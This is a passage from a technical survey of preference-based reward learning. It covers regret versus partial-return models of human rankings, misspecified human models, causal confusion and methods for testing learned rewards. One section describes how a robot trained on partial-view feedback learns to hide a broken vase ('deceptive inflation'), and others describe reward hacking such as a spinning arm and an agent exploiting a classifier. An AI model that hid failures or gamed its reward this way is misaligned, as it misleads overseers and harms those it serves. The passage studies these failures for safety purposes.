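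How much labellers can manipulate also depends on the form of their answers. In the analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeller can fake a strong preference by changing how often each option wins across many answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers labellers who can change only which option they choose, not how strongly they seem to prefer it. In that case, the usual training method converges to a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead changes the incentives by adjusting each worker's weight over time, which is meant to give honest workers more influence or payment in the long run.

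Most of this problem disappears with a single expert. With k experts, the lower limit on the loss is (k − 1)/k of the best possible value, which is zero when k = 1. The median of one person's weights is that person's weights, so the remedy then has the same guarantee as ordinary learning from comparisons. A lone expert has nobody to outvote and so gains nothing by exaggerating, and an honest ranking is the natural way to get the behaviour the expert wants. There is a small exception when data are limited. For example, the expert with a vase penalty of 3.9 could improve the robot's behaviour by misreporting one pair.

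However, this incentive for honesty exists only if the robot should do what the expert wants. If the expert is the only ranker and ranks on behalf of an employer, patients or the public, the expert's private goal can completely determine the learned reward. The expert who earns a bonus per parcel can report their own preferences honestly and still get a robot that breaks the company's vases.

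## When a cooperative expert ranks by something other than total reward

An expert who has the right goal and ranks honestly can still lead the learner to the wrong reward function. The learner sees only the ranking, so it has to assume how the expert derived that ranking from the goal. Nearly all the methods so far assume that the expert prefers the trajectory with the larger total reward, but people often judge in other ways.

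### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the desk. An expert compares two *segments*, short stretches of a trip, that both start three steps from the desk and last two steps. In the first, the robot moves toward the desk and ends one step from it. In the second, the robot moves away from the desk and ends five steps from it. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so an expert who compares total rewards should have no preference, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

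Researchers call the usual assumption the *partial return* model, since a segment collects only part of the trip's return. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge a segment by its *regret*, the amount its decisions cost compared with the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the highest return the robot can still achieve from state s. If every action has a predictable result, a segment that runs from state s to state s′ has

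regret = V\*(s) − (rewards in the segment + V\*(s′)).

V\* is −3 at three steps from the desk. The first segment therefore has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the second has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Using regret instead of return, with lower regret being better, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% probability that the expert prefers the first segment, compared with 50% under the partial return model.

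The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the segment ends just before the crash, so it contains no penalty. A second car avoids a crash but gets scraped, which incurs a small penalty. The first segment has the higher total reward, but the second has the lower regret.

The models make the same predictions when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. V\*(s) is then the same for both and V\*(s′) is zero, so only the rewards differ. To reduce this kind of mismatch, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses preferences over whole trajectories instead of segments.

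Ranking by total reward and ranking by regret can give different orders even for complete attempts when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100, so buying one loses 0.9 on average. Total reward ranks buying a winning ticket first, buying no ticket second and buying a losing ticket last. Regret ranks buying no ticket first and the other two equally, because buying was the same mistake both times.

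Knox and colleagues prove that a complete set of comparisons by regret determines the best policies, even if the expert never makes an error and the learner doesn't know the discount factor. Segments that contain only best actions have zero regret, the lowest possible, so they tie for first place, and the learner can identify the best actions from them. A ranking by regret also shows whether a gamble is worthwhile, which an error-free ranking by total reward may not. But the expert has to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a task they don't know well.

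### How people ranked in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep and 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Online workers learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

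Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives 0.69. The two models typically assigned probabilities of about 57% and 54% to the answers people gave, so even the better model describes people only loosely. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the segment in which the van's prospects improved more.

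The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model had produced policies worse than moving at random.

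### What a learner gets when it mistakes regret for reward

Most learners fit the partial return model anyway, often successfully. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If the expert ranks by regret, a learner that tries to fit rewards actually fits the *optimal advantage* of each action. This is zero for the best action in a state, and for any other action it is minus the return lost by taking it. In the coffee example, a step towards the desk has an advantage of 0, standing still −1 and a step away −2, although the true reward for all three is −1.

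A robot that maximises the sum of these numbers still goes to the desk. In general, the exact optimal advantage has the same best policies as the true reward, because it is the true reward with potential shaping, using V\* as the potential. It also speeds up training, since it penalises every mistake immediately. But it records which actions were best in one environment, not why they were good. If someone blocks the usual corridor, a learned advantage of 0 for entering it is no longer correct.

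Another problem is that the learned advantage can include a constant error at every step, which comparisons of equally long segments can't detect. In the coffee example, adding less than 1 per step does no harm without discounting. Adding more than 1 rewards the robot for standing still, so it never arrives.

Knox and colleagues found that the best *loop*, a segment that ends where it began, predicts this behaviour. If its total is positive, the robot can go round for ever instead of finishing. If it is negative, the robot hurries to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grids, they compared treating the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action with the highest advantage. The two methods gave different returns in only 75 runs, and the loop totals predicted the better method in 73 of them.

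A partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step. This brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, but often left some bias towards finishing or not finishing.

The 2023 analysis also covers how developers then trained chatbots on human preferences. They learned a score for single replies and trained the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, without adding up scores over a conversation. This procedure ignores the future if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages, because an advantage already reflects future rewards.

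### Getting people to rank as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people rank instead of changing the model. They used the delivery game and again taught participants the true reward. In one experiment, they showed participants each segment's total reward or its regret. In another, they taught participants to calculate one of the two. In a third, they changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

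The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows whether the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

| What changed | Intended basis for ranking | Did answers move towards it? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training | Total reward | Yes | Worse |
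| Training | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Better |
| Wording of the question | Total reward | Slightly | Better |
| Wording of the question | Regret | No clear change | Better |

Training people to compare total rewards made their answers fit the partial return model better, but the reward function learned from those answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to how much the partial return model leaves undetermined. An expert can therefore rank as the model assumes and still provide too little information to learn the reward well.

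Training in regret did not carry over to a second game, perhaps because it was tiring. People who received it reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. They also had less room to improve, since people with no training already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the partial return model.

Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, one question was meant to make people count both the rewards within a segment and where the van ended up. The only significant shift in their answers was towards regret, which depends on the decision to enter a tunnel and not on where the tunnel happened to lead.

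Showing figures on the screen requires knowing the true reward, so it can't be done in practice. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Their significance tests compare individual answers, so the results may look more certain than they are if answers from the same person tend to be similar. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of ranking. In the lottery example, ranking by total reward shows that winning is better than losing, and ranking by regret shows that the ticket isn't worth its price.

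### Failures the expert cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses comparisons by an expert who sees only part of each attempt. The expert forms a belief about the rest and ranks each attempt by its expected return under that belief. A learner that assumes the expert saw everything learns to measure how good an attempt looks to the expert.

Suppose a parcel is worth 1, a broken vase costs 6, and hiding the pieces costs 1 in lost time. On a long route with no vases, the robot delivers two parcels, for a return of 2. On a short route it delivers four parcels but breaks a vase and hides the pieces, for a return of 4 − 6 − 1 = −3. The expert sees only four parcels arrive, and believes with probability q that the robot has hidden a broken vase. To the expert, the short trip is worth

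q × (−3) + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 7q.

This is more than 2 whenever q is below 2/7, or about 29%. An expert who puts the chance at 10% values the trip at 3.3 and ranks it above the long one. If the robot had left the pieces on the floor, the expert would have valued the trip at −2, so the learned reward is higher when the robot hides them.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The robot needs no intention to deceive, only training on a reward that overvalues hidden failures.

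An expert who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*. In one of their examples, a software agent installs a package, and by default a successful installation leaves no message in the log. The agent can also produce a long log that confirms success, but the expert would rather not read it. If the expert usually takes silence to mean the agent skipped the job, the long log ranks higher, and the agent learns to produce it every time.

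Theorem 4.5 shows that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training on such comparisons leads to a worse policy. It assumes that a given state always looks the same to the expert. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its average return as the expert perceives it. The difference J_obs − J equals the expert's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the difference is larger. The trained policy must therefore have a larger overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, a smaller underestimate, which is overjustification, or both.

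A learner can try to correct for what the expert cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases. The standard method never found the best policy, while a learner given the expert's exact beliefs found it in three cases, one of them by luck.

Even exact knowledge of the expert's beliefs may not be enough to recover the true returns, because the expert gives the same value to all trips that look alike. If q is 50%, the short trip appears to be worth 0.5. This fits a return of −3 with a hidden breakage and 4 without one, but it fits the reverse equally well. Unless other comparisons separate the two cases, the learner cannot determine which is right.

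Theorem 5.4 shows that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the learner's model of the expert's beliefs cause at most proportionally small errors in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large, however, if very different trips look almost the same to the expert. Lang and colleagues suggest combining comparisons based on partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few harder-to-collect ones in which the expert sees everything.

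*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learner can't see the true state. For example, the learner might have the robot's sound recordings but no record of which vases broke. It estimates the hidden states with a learned model of the environment, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to those estimates. The bound on the reward error has three parts, due to the limited number of comparisons, errors in the environment model, and a term added to stabilise the fit. More comparisons shrink the first part but don't correct errors in the environment model.

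Errors in the estimated state can also build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the expected error stays below c/(1 − α), where c is the error added at each step and α limits how much of the earlier error carries over. This bound is 2c when α is 0.5 and 10c when α is 0.9.

The proof requires α < 1, which is a strong condition. If the observations distinguish the hidden states well, the probabilities of the possible next states must overlap by more than three quarters, whatever state the robot is in now. A robot that moves predictably doesn't meet this condition. Its estimates may still be stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

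### Short-sighted experts and imagined alternatives

An expert who sees everything may still give later rewards less weight than the learner assumes. When the penalty for a spill is 5, the careful six-second coffee trip scores higher than the hasty three-second one without discounting, but lower at γ = 0.9. An expert who discounts at that rate therefore sincerely ranks the hasty trip higher. A learner that assumes no discounting concludes that the penalty for a spill is less than 3.

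A learner that knows the expert's discount factor correctly concludes only that the penalty for a spill is less than about 6.6. A known bias can even be useful, because the biased expert's ranking shows whether the penalty is above or below a different threshold. A far-sighted expert's preference for the careful trip shows that the penalty is more than 3, so the two rankings together place it between 3 and 6.6.

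Chan, Critch and Dragan found in 2021 that a learner can make better inferences from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one if it knows the type of irrationality. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites this result and a 2019 study on learning people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, which concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

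An expert may switch between standards. Suppose someone judges the two coffee segments by total reward half of the time and by regret the other half. They prefer the segment that heads for the desk with probability 50% when judging by total reward and 98% when judging by regret, which averages to 74%. A Bradley–Terry learner then infers a difference of about 1 between the segments, although the difference is 0 in total reward and 4 in regret.

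The learner can also be wrong about the alternatives a person had in mind. If someone takes the stairs because the lift is broken, a learner that thinks the lift was working may infer that they dislike lifts. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that such mistakes about the *choice set* can be catastrophic in some cases.

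An expert who ranks two trajectories by regret can see both, but also compares each segment with the best thing the robot could have done, which the expert may misjudge. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and the expert thinks the desk is three steps away through a door. The expert doesn't know that the door is locked and that the only route is a seven-step corridor.

| Two-step segment | Regret as the expert sees it | Actual regret |
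|---|---|---|
| Towards the locked door | 0 | 4 |
| Along the corridor | 4 | 0 |

There is a 98% probability that the expert prefers the segment that leads to the locked door, although the robot made the better decision in the other segment. A learner that assumes the expert knew about the lock must infer that approaching the door is good for some other reason.

### How sensitive reward learning is to a wrong model

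Every model of an expert is at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model can change the learned reward. Hong et al. and Skalse and Abate study this for demonstrations, where the learner infers a reward from someone's actions. Unlike the results on regret and partial observability above, their theorems don't apply directly to comparisons.

Hong and colleagues measure errors in the model by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the ones the learner assumes. It is zero when the two match. In Theorem 2, they show that for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model error, there is a demonstrator who stays within that limit but causes the squared error in the inferred reward to be more than half of the largest possible value.

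The construction makes the exact actions in the data far more likely under a very different reward, a billion times more likely in one example. It changes the probabilities only within a range of actions so narrow that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

Theorem 3 gives a condition under which the error stays proportional. The probabilities of actions must be *strongly log-concave* in the numbers that describe the reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as one of those numbers increases, it must not become attractive again when the number increases further. Then

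expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average model error,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the average covers the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving the model error halves the bound on the squared error, so the bound on the error itself falls by about 30%.

The theorem guarantees little if the bound on the model error is loose. Hong and colleagues derive a bound for short-sighted demonstrators, but it is too loose to be useful, even for a tiny bias. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7. By the same measure, always taking one of the four actions differs from choosing at random by only 1.4.

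Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The reward error shrank as the researchers made the assumed model more like these people's real behaviour, and there was no sign that a small mismatch caused a large error. But this was an easy test, because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

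Skalse and Abate object to measuring the reward error by the numerical distance between two rewards. That distance is large between r and 100r, even though they lead to the same decisions, and small between 0.01r and −0.01r, which rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

By this measure, none of the usual models of noisy behaviour can guarantee a small reward error, however small the model error. Someone pursuing 0.01r or −0.01r hardly cares what happens and acts almost at random in either case. A tiny error in the assumed behaviour can therefore make the learner mistake one reward for the other, even though the distance between them is 1, the maximum.

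Skalse and Abate also show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor or the environment's probabilities, no general guarantee can be given that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. In the standard models, misjudging the demonstrator's noise level does no harm because it affects only the scale of the inferred reward.

The two papers disagree partly because they measure error differently. Mistaking 0.01r for −0.01r is a very small error by Hong and colleagues' measure and the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. The second measure better reflects what a robot would do, because a robot that maximises the wrong reward here does the opposite of what the expert wants. But Skalse and Abate's theorems cover the worst case over a very wide range of rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner that considers fewer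 rewards might avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is among those it considers.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors. If two trajectories differ in return by 0.01, the expert prefers the better one with probability 50.25%. If every reward had the opposite sign, that probability would be 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point in the assumed probabilities can reverse the inferred preference. If the returns differ by 4, the probabilities are 98% and 2%, and a small error cannot reverse the inferred preference. Clear-cut comparisons protect against small errors in the model, but not against large ones such as the expert's false belief about the locked door.

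## Testing the learned reward without the true one

Researchers usually test a learned reward by comparing it with a known true reward. The T-REX experiments used game scores as the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) checks how closely the learned and true rewards agree in ranking a large, varied set of trajectories. Such tests show how well a method works in general, but someone who has only an expert's ranking can't run them. They can still ask the expert more questions, and which questions are useful depends on how learned rewards tend to fail.

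### Why correct predictions are not enough

One way to test a learned reward is to leave some comparisons out of the fitting and check whether the reward predicts them. It is better to hold back whole trajectories than only pairs. If the training data ranks trajectory A above C and C above B, any reward that fits both comparisons also ranks A above B, so predicting that pair adds no evidence that the reward is right. Comparisons between new trajectories avoid this problem and also reveal whether a network has merely memorised the old ones.

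However, the new trajectories usually come from the same source as the old ones. If the delivery robot stopped to sweep up every vase it broke, a reward that penalises lost minutes instead of breakages will predict every held-out comparison correctly. The mistake shows only in behaviour that no ranked trip contained. Training favours the behaviour with the highest learned reward, even if that reward is too high, so a small average error on recorded trips is weak evidence about the trips the trained robot will make.

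*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this gap can persist however much data the learner has. Its example has four options, which could describe a delivery robot choosing whether to cut across a flower bed, which lowers the true reward by 1, and whether to deliver an extra letter, which raises it by 0.1.

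| Option | Crosses the flower bed | Delivers the letter | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The expert compares options 1 and 2 repeatedly, but compares options 2 and 3 only once. An expert whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model has a 27% chance of getting that single comparison wrong. If so, the fitted reward gives crossing the flower bed a positive value, and the robot picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with option 4. Only one of the n comparisons concerns the flower bed, so the error on comparisons of the same kind becomes negligible as n grows, but the chance of choosing badly stays at 27%. By Theorem 3.9, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

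Zhu and colleagues also describe a remedy that, like the OPAC algorithm, scores each policy by the least favourable reward still compatible with the data. A single comparison leaves the value of crossing the flower bed very uncertain, so a cautious learner avoids it. The learner's loss is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the weights are limited in size, the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the data cover the features of the best option. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) derives bounds for cautious and ordinary learners that depend on coverage in the same way.

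Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to everything the untrained policy outputs. A less accurate model whose rewards differ more can improve the policy faster. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it.

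### Causal confusion in robot tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated robots to study how learners come to reward things that merely accompany success. The three main tasks were touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

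The researchers made trajectories of varying quality by adding random actions to a well-trained policy, and a program ranked them by the true reward. The largest training set contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories, and the test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards. The results are averages over three runs.

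| Task and test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching, 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

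In every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in those data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth, then past it and behind the person's head. In nearly all the recordings the spoon had approached from the front, so the learned reward was higher when the signed distance to the mouth was smaller, and that distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

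More comparisons did not reliably help. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the feeding task, though, the success rate rose from 6% to 60%.

Tien and colleagues varied several conditions to see what made the problem worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Reacher's true reward does not depend on joint angles or speeds. The more of these inputs the learner received, the worse the arm performed, and removing them all helped greatly. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward really does depend on.
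- **Errors in the ranking.** They simulated an expert with Bradley–Terry errors, a slightly short-sighted one, one who skipped pairs of poor attempts, and one who answered wrongly 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while performance fell sharply. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
- **Missing information.** When the learner could not see where the food was, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the gap in information harmed the reward and not the robot's ability to act.
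- **Complicated goals.** Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force all at once. The learner had the necessary measurements but could not combine them. Performance improved greatly when it received a ready-made signal for a successful scratch.

They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping or scale. In the feeding task, a reward learned from error-prone answers was closer to the true one (0.136) than a reward learned from perfect answers (0.165) on the behaviour used for learning. On the behaviour that training produced, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 for error-prone answers and 0.130 for perfect ones, so testing only on the behaviour used for learning would have led to choosing the wrong reward.

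The trouble starts when a policy leaves the ranked behaviour, so one possible remedy is to penalise it for leaving. Zhu and colleagues think their theory supports such penalties, but Tien and colleagues got worse results when they tried one. They used a trained classifier to measure how far the policy had departed, and the agent also exploited the classifier's errors. This result is evidence against that particular penalty rather than against caution in general.

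### Misleading cues in a fixed set of recordings

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks to study reward confusion when the learner can use only existing recordings. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Recorded agents often walk to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success. An agent that learns to value calm water can then earn the learned reward by standing still anywhere, without reaching the goal.

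Their remedy, IMPEC, builds one complete ranking instead of collecting separate pairs. It chooses the recording whose place in the ranking would give the most information about the reward, then has the expert compare it with recordings already ranked until its place is clear. Equally good recordings share a place. IMPEC then derives all the comparisons that follow from the new position.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava to avoid, and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room. Every method did badly at walking to a particular door, with returns between 1.6 and 1.7. The methods differed mainly in how often a run settled on the misleading cue. Each method had only five runs per task, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

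IMPEC may also be sensitive to ranking errors, which were kept rare in the experiments. Since it derives many comparisons from each placement, one misplaced recording produces many wrong labels. It can also only choose among existing recordings, so if calm water and success always occur together in them, no ranking can separate the two. In the three tasks with no glass of water, the misleading pattern held in about 90% of training cases, which left some exceptions to find.

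### Comparisons that separate rival features

A practitioner who can produce new trajectories can use them to test whether the learned reward holds up when correlations in the ranked data are broken. They can list features that rise and fall together in that data, such as broken vases and lost minutes, then make pairs of trajectories in which one feature rises and the other doesn't. With these pairs held out of the fitting, they can check whether the learned reward scores the expert's preferred trajectory higher in each pair.

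Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a learned reward can do well on ordinary held-out pairs even when it relies on the wrong feature. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. The learned reward for picking up the cube correctly predicted 98% of ordinary held-out comparisons, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, the swap reduced accuracy on a cube-pulling task from 100% to 5%. A score that far below 50% means the network was following colour almost every time.

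Their remedy is to ask the expert for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the network uses to represent trajectories. Training then uses the part of the reward along that direction to explain the preference, and discourages using the rest. In an experiment with two tasks in which the larger cube had opposite colours, adding reasons to an ordinary fit to both tasks raised accuracy on swapped pairs from 60% to 82% for picking and from 82% to 94% for placing. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy for picking was still 78%. Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

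Separating comparisons detect only confusions that somebody already suspects, and they can't help if the learner has no input for the feature that matters. They also require somebody to stage the trips or simulate them.

### Disagreement among plausible rewards

Instead of fitting one reward, a learner can keep many that explain the ranking and see where they disagree. It can train an ensemble of networks, as T-REX did for the robot tasks, or use a *posterior distribution*, which gives every candidate reward a probability:

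P(r | ranking) ∝ P(ranking | r) × P(r),

where P(r) is the probability before the ranking and P(ranking | r) comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

The single reward fitted to the delivery ranking A, C, B, D makes the robot break a vase to deliver four more parcels. About half of the rewards that fit the ranking score that choice below keeping the vase intact, but the single reward doesn't show this.

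Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applied this idea to Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. It first trains a network to summarise the screen in 64 features, then treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Each demonstration's feature totals need to be computed only once, so a laptop could draw 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes. One matrix multiplication then gives any policy's return under all of them.

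The table gives the average predicted return and a lower bound that the predicted return exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. The partly trained agents are the best of four in each game.

| Game and policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
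| Breakout, trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

An agent that did nothing in Beam Rider survived for almost 100,000 steps, so even a tiny positive reward per step added up to a high return. It looked like the best policy by average predicted return, but not by the lower bound, because some plausible reward functions gave it a slightly negative reward at each step, and these added up too.

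In Breakout, the lower bound wrongly marked the best-playing agent as far riskier than the one that never started the game. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the ranking contained no evidence about the high rows of bricks that the good agent was hitting. Disagreement shows that a policy depends on something the ranking doesn't settle, which can be either a loophole or an excellent new strategy.

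The measure also misses errors that all the candidates share. If every large cube is red, five networks may all learn to reward redness instead of size and agree completely. A posterior over reward weights would still give probability to both explanations, but only if the features include both size and colour. Drawing more samples can't reveal that the expert ranked by the wrong goal, because every candidate is fitted to the same ranking.

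### Showing the expert what the robot does

The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and show the expert its behaviour beside the best demonstrations, because this reveals what the reward encourages. An expert would quickly notice an arm that spins instead of reaching, or T-REX agents that make no progress in Hero or only prolong a game of Pong.

If the expert ranks the new behaviour below a demonstration, the practitioner should check whether the learned reward does too. If it doesn't, the reward is wrong. If it does, the training algorithm has failed to find behaviour that the reward already rates higher. In a test by Tien and colleagues on HalfCheetah with 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward gave a return of 191 to the policy trained on it and 816 to a policy trained on the true reward. The first policy was poor, but more training might have fixed it without asking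 the expert anything more.

The new ranking should then go into the data. Brown and colleagues did this in Breakout with just two recordings, ranking one by the good agent above the 12 demonstrations and one by the idle agent, which never released the ball, below them. Refitting raised the good agent's lower bound from −370.2 to 289.1 and lowered the idle agent's average prediction from 41.2 to −5.0.

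The practitioner has to train a new policy after each refit, since the corrected reward may have a different flaw that the new policy may exploit. The expert also can't catch failures that are out of view, and can easily miss rare ones. If the robot breaks a vase on 1% of its trips, there is about a 90% chance that ten recorded trips will show no breakage.

### Changing the environment

A reward that relies on a misleading cue can pass all these tests in one building if the cue always matches what the expert wants there. The next step is to change something the expert doesn't care about, such as the position of the desk, and train a new policy on the same reward, since running the old policy would mainly test the behaviour it had already learned. The expert then ranks the new policy's behaviour as before.

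Chen and colleagues designed half of their tasks for this purpose. In one, the correct door was usually in the upper wall during training but could be in any wall during testing. A reward for walking to the upper wall therefore works well in training but fails in testing.

A policy can fail in a new environment even when the reward is right. Chen and colleagues describe agents in the video game CoinRun that were rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there. To check for this, the practitioner can compare the learned reward for the failed attempt with that for a good one. If the failed attempt scores lower, the policy is at fault.

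This test detects rewards that depend on cues specific to one place, or that encode which moves were best there instead of why they were best. It covers only the changes the tester makes. The transfer theorems imply that success in several buildings does not guarantee success in the next, so the changes should resemble the conditions the robot will meet.

### Scoring a reward without training a policy on it

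Training a policy for every candidate reward is expensive, and a poor result may be the training algorithm's fault. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a score that needs neither this training nor a true reward. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, PPAC, starts from pairs of better and worse trajectories:

1. Train a policy to imitate the worse trajectories.
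2. Use the better trajectories to estimate how valuable each action is to the expert.
3. Move the policy towards the expert in small steps, and save a series of policies that should improve steadily.
4. Run the saved policies, add up the candidate reward for each, and compare the resulting order with the order in which they were made.

A score of 1 means the orders match, and −1 means they are opposite. Wang and colleagues tested five rewards of known quality on a grid task, in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, and on HalfCheetah. The table compares PPAC with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which checks the original pairs directly and gave the same scores on both tasks.

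| Candidate reward | TAC | PPAC, grid task | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC did not detect even the large unrelated bonus, probably because the better and worse trajectories were so different that the bonus never changed their order. PPAC's comparisons were closer because they included the intermediate policies.

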